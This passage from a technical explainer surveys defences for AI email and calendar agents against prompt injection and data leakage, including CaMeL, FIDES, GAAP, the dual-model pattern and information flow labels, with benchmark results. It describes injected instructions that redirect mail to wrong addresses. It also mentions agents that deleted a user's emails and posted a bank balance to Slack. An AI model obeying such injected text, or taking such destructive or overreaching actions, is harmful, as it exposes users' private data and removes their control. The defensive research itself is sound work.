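Meta says the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and should supplement least privilege rather than replace it. For example, nobody had attacked the agent that deleted Yue's emails, so an assistant restricted to trusted senders could have complied with the rule and still deleted them.

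### Splitting the work between agents

A developer can divide the three properties between agents instead of giving one up. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action, and describes several ways to ensure this.

Under plan-then-execute, the agent decides on its tool calls before it reads any outside text. For the briefing, it would commit to searching the calendar and the mail, looking up the attendees and sending them one message. An instruction in the stranger's description then can't add a deletion or another recipient. It can still change what the message says, and the plan already includes sending that message to the stranger.

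Another design, called map-reduce, gives each outside document to a separate helper agent that has no dangerous tools and can return only a restricted answer. One helper might read the invitation and return a date, a time and a list of addresses, whose format ordinary software can check. A helper that reads old emails might return only "relevant" or "not relevant". The paper's dual-model design goes further by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

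When a separate agent reads the user's data, the important safeguard is restricting what it can send back. Gemini's separate calendar agent still let an injected instruction through because it passed on a meeting's title as free text. Anthropic adds that developers may trust a helper agent's report more than a raw email because their own system produced it, which would make the report a better route for an attacker than the email.

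The drawback is that the helpers can report only limited information. A date and a list of addresses are enough to schedule a meeting, but a useful briefing also explains what the stranger wants to discuss, which is hard to do without free text. Splitting the work therefore suits sorting, scheduling and extracting details better than summarising.

### What a 93% approval rate means

The remaining option is to ask the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests, and concluded that people pay less attention to each request the more they receive.

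The figure alone doesn't prove this. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses those 10 and another 60 that seem unnecessary approves 93%. A user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but that includes about nine of the harmful ones. To tell the two apart, a company would have to include some requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they do refuse.

Other evidence from Anthropic suggests that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Experienced users set Claude Code to approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. This may be a sensible way to oversee an hour-long programming task that leaves its changes on disk, but it doesn't suit email, because a message is sent before anyone can interrupt.

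Claude Code's sandbox could cut permission requests by 84% because most commands inside the boundary can't do much harm, so the user doesn't need to be asked about them. A mail tool acts outside that boundary, so a code sandbox won't reduce requests to send mail. Drafts can reduce them, because the assistant can write and revise without asking, and the user decides once, at the end, whether to send.

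MiniScope reduces permission prompts by grouping similar calls. In a test covering three months of Gmail use, with simulated users and tasks, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of their requests, depending on how cautious they were. Even the lowest rate meant interrupting the user for nearly one request in five. For one user, grouping required about a quarter as many confirmations as asking separately about each kind of call.

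### What to show, and when not to ask

A useful permission request shows the user the exact action, data and recipient. GAAP's requests, for example, show a file and the address it would go to. A request for general permission to "send and delete messages" in Gmail, like one in MiniScope's example, doesn't show what would be sent or to whom.

For the briefing, the user should see the full text, every recipient's address and a clear mark next to anyone outside the company. The harness should take these from the actual tool call, because an injected instruction can make a description written by the model misleading. Supabase warns users to check that none of the request is hidden off screen. The approval should cover only that version of the message, so the assistant can't change it afterwards.

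Even a clear permission request won't help a user whom a fraudster has already persuaded. The employee in Anthropic's phishing exercise had just pasted in the instructions for stealing the cloud credentials, so they would presumably have approved the theft if asked.

A fixed rule is better than asking the user when the right answer hardly ever changes. An assistant that prepares briefings never needs to delete mail permanently or forward a password-reset link, so asking about either only gives the user a chance to approve it by mistake.

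Asking the user makes sense when the decision depends on something only they know. No scope or recipient list can determine whether the stranger should see last year's prices, but the user probably can after reading the paragraph. Approvals are harder to use for background work, where Meta acknowledges they can be disruptive or ineffective. If the assistant prepares the briefing overnight, it can leave a draft for the morning. If the user has told it to send the briefing before they wake up, nobody will check it first, so the assistant should leave out all private mail.

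## Can software track private data and stop it going to the wrong person?

A recipient check can confirm that the briefing is going to a genuine correspondent, but it can't detect that one paragraph came from somebody else's private email. To catch that, software has to record where each piece of data came from and keep that record attached while the assistant copies, summarises and combines the data. This technique is called information flow control and dates back to Denning (1976). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents.

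### Labels and the check before a tool call

The software labels every piece of data. For privacy, a useful label is the list of people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, suggest that the list for an email could be its sender and recipients. If the software combines two texts, the result could reveal something from either, so only people on both lists may read it.

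Suppose the other attendee at tomorrow's meeting is a colleague. The labels might then look like this.

| Text | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| The stranger's invitation | User, colleague, stranger |
| Old emails between the user and the colleague | User, colleague |
| The user's notes about the stranger | User |
| A briefing based on the invitation and the emails | User, colleague |
| A briefing based on all three | User |

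A single line from the user's notes is enough to take the colleague off the list.

Privacy labels limit where data may go. Labels can also record whether data is trusted, as with saved memories, to limit what it may influence. A mixture is only as trusted as its least trusted source.

The harness compares labels before it runs a tool call. Let L be the set of labels on everything the call would send, P the set of parties that would receive it, and A the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a label and a party. The harness runs the call only if

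(ℓ, p) ∈ A for every ℓ in L and every p in P.

The check blocks the call if any pair is missing from A. If the briefing combines three sources and goes to two people, all six pairs must be in A. The parties can also include the mail provider and the company that runs the model. Because the check only compares sets, the wording of an email can't change its outcome, as long as the labels are right.

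It is difficult to label a language model's output correctly. Software can track which inputs each line of an ordinary program uses, but a model draws on its whole context at once, and nobody can reliably tell which source influenced a given sentence. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), the only safe assumption at present is that a model's output carries every label of its input. Under that assumption, one private note in the context restricts everything the model writes afterwards.

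### The dual-model design

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed keeping outside text away from the model that can call tools. This "privileged" model receives the user's request, while a separate "quarantined" model with no tools reads emails and web pages. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a variable name and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model requests a summary of the variable's contents, the quarantined model writes one, and the controller stores it under a second name. Finally, the privileged model, which has read neither the email nor the summary, instructs the controller to display the second variable's contents to the user.

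The design trusts the user, the controller and the privileged model. It tracks which text is untrusted, but not whose private data the text contains. If the controller works, an instruction in an email can't determine which tools the assistant calls. Willison published no tests of the design. He called it "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A user could undo the separation by pasting a stranger's text into a request.

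In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a further problem, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model can plan the right steps without reading the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address. Text planted in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the correct plan then sends the document to the wrong person.

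### CaMeL: tracking the values as well as the steps

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, closes this gap. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. The paper calls these tags capabilities, though they differ from the file references Hardy proposed.

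Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. In Bob's case, the tags show that the address came from the notes. A policy might let the assistant write to addresses the user already trusts and require approval for any other.

If the user's request, the planning model, the tools and the policies can be trusted, CaMeL prevents outside text from changing the planned steps and lets data go only where the policies allow. The planning model never sees the contents of the user's mail, so a smaller model on the user's computer could read the mail instead, which would keep it from the planning model's provider.

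Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL does worse on tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant finds along the way, because it has to write the whole program before starting. Stanley and colleagues measured a lower completion rate for CaMeL than for GAAP on AgentDojo. They also cite a 0% result for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more unexpected steps, and attribute it to CaMeL being unable to replan.

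Debenedetti and colleagues say in their paper that prompt injection is not yet solved. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison, who is otherwise enthusiastic, says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

### FIDES: hiding only what would restrict the agent

FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model adjust its plan as tool results arrive. Each result carries a trust label and a privacy label. If a result is less trusted than the model's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it. Opening it makes the whole context untrusted, which restricts later tool calls.

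Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the last three emails for a meeting request and create an event if there is one. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planning model reads that answer, so a stranger who wrote one of the emails has at most one bit of influence over what it does next. A second query extracts the date and the names, which go to the calendar tool without the planning model reading them. The stranger can still propose a bad time but can't change the task. Costa and colleagues left such restricted answers out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

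FIDES treats the user, the model's configuration and the tools as trusted. Its rules allow a consequential action only from a trusted context, and allow data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues, from the same research group, require only one of these conditions. If no untrusted text has influenced a call, they assume the user intended the disclosure. This assumption is reasonable for defending against attackers, but it would probably have let Shane Mac's agent post his bank balance to the company Slack, since no outsider was involved.

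The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers private data that passes directly into something an attacker can see, but not what the attacker might infer from the assistant's choice of calls.

In AgentDojo's attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and ruled them out. One of their reasons for excluding cases like these was that the injected text changed only what the assistant wrote, without altering its steps or leaking anything. In the briefing, such a change could still mislead the colleague.

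The next table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, the ordinary agent completes 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completes 50%. Hiding text in variables therefore recovers about a fifth of the loss. The travel group is an exception. Many travel tools are allowed to run on untrusted data, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's score, while GPT-4o's mistakes with the variables lowered FIDES's score. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

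Kolluri and colleagues object to comparisons like this one. They argue that an unprotected agent is safe only if a person approves each consequential action, so researchers should also count approvals. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Their improved planner, Prudentia, shows the model the labels and rules so it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES and completed 73.2% of tasks, against 75.7%.

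FIDES began as a research prototype. In May 2026, Microsoft released it as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers, according to *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### GAAP: permission for each item and each recipient

CaMeL and FIDES both require somebody to decide which data is trustworthy. GAAP, which Stanley and colleagues published in April 2026, treats all data as untrustworthy and the model itself as potentially hostile. It focuses on where private data may go.

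A private-data store holds items such as a date of birth under plain names. The model receives the names but not the values. When a plan needs a value, GAAP's interpreter fetches it and labels it with its name. If an item is missing, GAAP prompts the user to supply it. An optional search tool can suggest a value from the user's files, which the user has to confirm. Data from outside the store also gets a label, such as the path of its source file.

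The model writes its plan in a small language that Stanley and colleagues designed for this purpose. Each numbered line either calls a tool or chooses which line comes next. A line can refer to the result of an earlier one, so the model can plan to read a file, look up Alice's address and email her the file without seeing the file or the address. The researchers considered using Python but found that existing tools for tracking data through Python programs were incomplete.

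A permissions database, which starts empty, records which items may go to which parties. When a tool call would send an item to a party and the database has no entry covering this, GAAP pauses and asks the user, for example, whether the contents of a particular file may go to a particular email address. The user can always allow it, always refuse it, or allow it once, and can change the decision later.

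GAAP uses tool annotations, short descriptions that people write for each tool, to determine who receives what. They let GAAP ask the user for permission to send one file to one address, rather than everything in the user's files to everyone the mail tool can reach. Annotations also describe what a service may send back. For instance, a restaurant's ordering tool may return the list of dishes but never the password. In the researchers' experience, writing annotations for one server takes minutes.

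Finally, a disclosure log records every item GAAP has let out and who received it. Suppose the assistant checks the user in for a flight and gives the airline a passport number. A week later, the user asks it to fetch the confirmation from the airline and email it to a friend. The log shows that the airline has the passport number, so GAAP labels the confirmation as possibly containing it and asks before sending the email. CaMeL and FIDES don't keep labels from one task to the next. The log covers only what went out through GAAP, so it would miss a number the user had typed into the airline's website.

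### When a plan branches or has to change

A message can reveal private data without containing any. Suppose an assistant is following a plan to ask a stranger for a postponement if the user's old emails mention a lawsuit. Even if the request doesn't mention the lawsuit, the stranger would learn something about the emails by receiving it.

GAAP therefore adds the label of the data behind a decision to every call that depends on the decision. It finds the first line that all branches must reach, and labels everything before that line. If the plan contains a loop, the whole loop gets the label. In the example, the postponement request would carry the label of the old emails, and GAAP would send it only if the user allowed those emails to reach the stranger. When GAAP refuses a call, it labels the error message too, so that a later step can't reveal the refusal.

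Plans also have to change when results are surprising. In GAAP, a plan can end by sending the model selected results and requesting a new plan. GAAP first checks that the user allows the model's provider to see those results. It then attaches the results' labels to every call in the new plan, because the model could have used the results anywhere in it. A well-written plan passes on as little as possible. For the briefing, that might be only the fact that the mail search found nothing.

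### The meeting briefing under GAAP

The assistant's plan is to search the calendar and the mail, look up the contacts, have a quarantined model write the briefing, and email it separately to the colleague and the stranger. The briefing carries the labels of the invitation, the old emails and the user's notes. Suppose the user answers GAAP's questions as follows.

| Item | To the model's provider | To the colleague | To the stranger |
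|---|---|---|---|
| The invitation | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The old emails | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| The notes about the stranger | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

GAAP allows the email to the colleague, who may receive all three items, but blocks the email to the stranger, who may receive only the invitation. It would block that email even if the briefing quoted neither the emails nor the notes, because it tracks what the quarantined model read rather than what the briefing contains. The user could then ask for a new version based only on the invitation. If the quarantined model receives nothing else, the new text carries only the invitation's label and may go to the stranger.

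If the invitation contained an instruction to forward the old emails to another address, and the model obeyed, GAAP would find no entry for that address and ask the user whether to allow it. A user who noticed that the address belonged to neither attendee would refuse, but if the user approved the request, the emails would be sent to that address.

GAAP checks each call when the plan reaches it, so a refusal can leave a job half done, as happened in this example. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a system that checks the labels through the whole plan before running any of it. In *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a compiler accepts or rejects each piece of model-written code as a whole, so nothing in a rejected piece runs. With a check of the whole plan, neither attendee would have received the briefing until the user had changed the request. This would have avoided a half-done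 job but would not have made the data any more private.

### How GAAP performed

Stanley and colleagues built a test suite of 20 tasks, with 48 tools on 10 servers. The tasks included ordering food, finding a meeting time and emailing a file. They combined each task with seven attacks, which placed hostile text in a file, a shop's list of discounts or the earlier conversation. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

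GAAP blocked every disclosure in a test of seven attacks. All seven succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent. Five did so against an agent with a second model judging its tool calls, and five against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes a policy for each task. The researchers left CaMeL out because it would have needed the private data in the prompt and all permissions fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show whether GAAP or CaMeL is more secure.

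The perfect score covers 140 combinations, but the researchers estimate that the attack had a chance of working in only 64 of them. For instance, the attack hidden in a list of discounts applied only to the tenth of tasks that used coupons. The attacks also didn't adapt to GAAP. Neither limitation matters very much, because the argument for GAAP rests on its design rather than its score. An attacker who fully controls the model still can't create an entry in the permissions database. The test mainly shows that the software does what the design requires.

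GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn. For these two outside benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results include the effect of GAAP's way of planning but exclude the effect of refusals. They attribute failures in about 4% of tasks to GAAP's structure. In one such failure, the plan included an instruction for a later step never to repeat a purchase, and the assistant gave up when the shop required a one-time code and another attempt.

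The larger drawbacks are speed and cost. The protected agent took 188 seconds per task on average, compared with 28 for the unprotected one. Three minutes is tolerable for a briefing due tomorrow but slow for a question about this afternoon's appointments. Running the two outside benchmarks cost $80.78 instead of $28.25, or about 51 cents per task instead of 18. Much of the extra expense comes from writing branches of the plan that never run. Stanley and colleagues suggest using a more concise language, or writing each part of the plan only when the assistant needs it.

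### How often the user has to answer

The briefing could require up to nine answers, one for each pair in the table above. Stanley and colleagues reply that fewer questions are needed as the database fills. Over 100 tasks, saved permissions reduced the average from 3.8 questions per task to 1.5. One early task needed 57 questions without saved permissions and 7 with them. Conseca averaged 0.2 questions per task, but it often decided without asking that a disclosure was safe.

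The saving is probably smaller in real life. Eighty of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, so the same items and recipients recurred. Someone who meets new people every week would keep facing new pairs of items and recipients. Stanley and colleagues mention that a model trained on the user's preferences could answer in the user's place, but acknowledge that this would give up the guarantee.

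Saved permissions are also risky because a disclosure that was appropriate when the user approved it may not be appropriate later. Kolluri and colleagues let users mark a whole document as trusted, so a to-do list with ten items needs one approval instead of ten. They deliberately don't offer this shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. For sensitive items, GAAP's option to allow a disclosure just once fits their argument better than a permanent permission.

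The breadth of each label matters as much as the number of questions. An annotation that labels every email separately makes the user answer a question about each one, while a single label for the whole mailbox means that one careless approval releases years of mail to the colleague.

### Labels that spread too widely

As an assistant combines more sources, its output collects more labels and fewer people are allowed to receive it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. One of its suggestions is to estimate how much each source contributed to an output. This would allow more sharing, but the harness would again be relying on an estimate.

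An experiment with office tasks shows how strict the basic rule can be. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent whose command-line programs also carry labels. In one run, the agent had to send a meeting invitation using a date from an email that the invitees weren't allowed to read. It asked the user to confirm the date instead of sending the invitation. The agent followed the rule correctly, since even a date can come from a private message, but most people would find the question silly.

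Stanley and colleagues report that over-labelling caused no failures in their 20 tasks. They attribute this to the plan's ability to choose which results go back to the model, and say GAAP could also adopt other researchers' methods for removing irrelevant text from the context first. But 20 mostly short tasks are a weak test of a problem that grows with time. The disclosure log keeps every entry, so results from a service that has received many items may carry the labels of all those items, unless an annotation rules some out.

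### Wrong annotations and private data in the prompt

GAAP's guarantee depends on accurate annotations describing each tool. If an annotation omits a party that receives the data, GAAP never asks about that party. Stanley and colleagues print a mail annotation that lists only the recipient, although they note elsewhere that an email also reveals its contents to the mail provider. The omission hardly matters for text already in that provider's mailbox. It would matter for a medical file from the user's disk, as would omitting the connector's maker if the maker secretly kept copies, as the maker of the fake Postmark connector did.

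The researchers propose an open, shared library of tool annotations that anyone can audit, much as programmers now rely on public security software. GAAP assumes the worst about a tool with no annotations, which is safe but leads to broad and confusing questions. An audit can establish what a published tool does, but a remote service may do something else with the data it receives.

Users can also bypass the labels by accident. GAAP treats the prompt as public, so people are supposed to refer to private items by name, for example by asking whether they can vote "given my age" rather than stating the age. If the user asks for the briefing to be short because they have surgery in the afternoon, no label protects that fact. The model's provider learns it immediately, and the assistant could repeat it to the stranger without asking the user first.

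Stanley and colleagues propose software that automatically removes private details from prompts, but users would have to trust that software. Alternatively, GAAP could label the whole prompt and ask before sharing it. Relying on people to phrase requests carefully seems the weakest part of the design, because much of these assistants' appeal is that people can talk to them naturally.

### What GAAP doesn't try to prevent

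GAAP protects confidentiality but not integrity, so it would not stop the stranger's invitation from giving the colleague a false agenda, and it would not have saved Yue's emails. The weakness appeared even in a benchmark task without an attacker. The assistant had to find a password-reset email, but the quarantined model chose one from the wrong sender, and the finished plan used that sender's address without any check.

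Stanley and colleagues reply that GAAP can work alongside systems that stop untrusted data from controlling actions, such as CaMeL and FIDES. They didn't test a combination, and other experiments suggest that it would complete fewer tasks. Girrens and Wang's system completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks without label checks and 29% with them, mostly because legitimate tasks use outside information in actions that require trusted input. The checks lowered the attack success rate only from 0.4% to zero, because planning before reading any outside text had already stopped nearly every attack in the benchmark. Girrens and Wang used a small model, which may partly explain the low completion rates but not the drop, since both versions used it.

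Kim and colleagues got better results with a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and a simulated person who approved exceptions and never made a mistake. In their 17 office tasks, which included email and calendar work, the agent completed 88% of runs and needed 1.2 approvals per completed run. An agent that asked for approval before every call it couldn't guarantee was safe completed 96% but needed 6.7 approvals per completed run. No attack succeeded, even though the researchers let the attacker dictate the model's output as soon as the model had read any hostile text.

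The averages combine kinds of task with very different success rates. When all the data came from trusted sources, the agent completed every run without any approvals. Tasks that mixed private data with untrusted text, as the meeting briefing does, succeeded in 21 of 27 runs with the perfect approver and in 6 of 27 without an approver.
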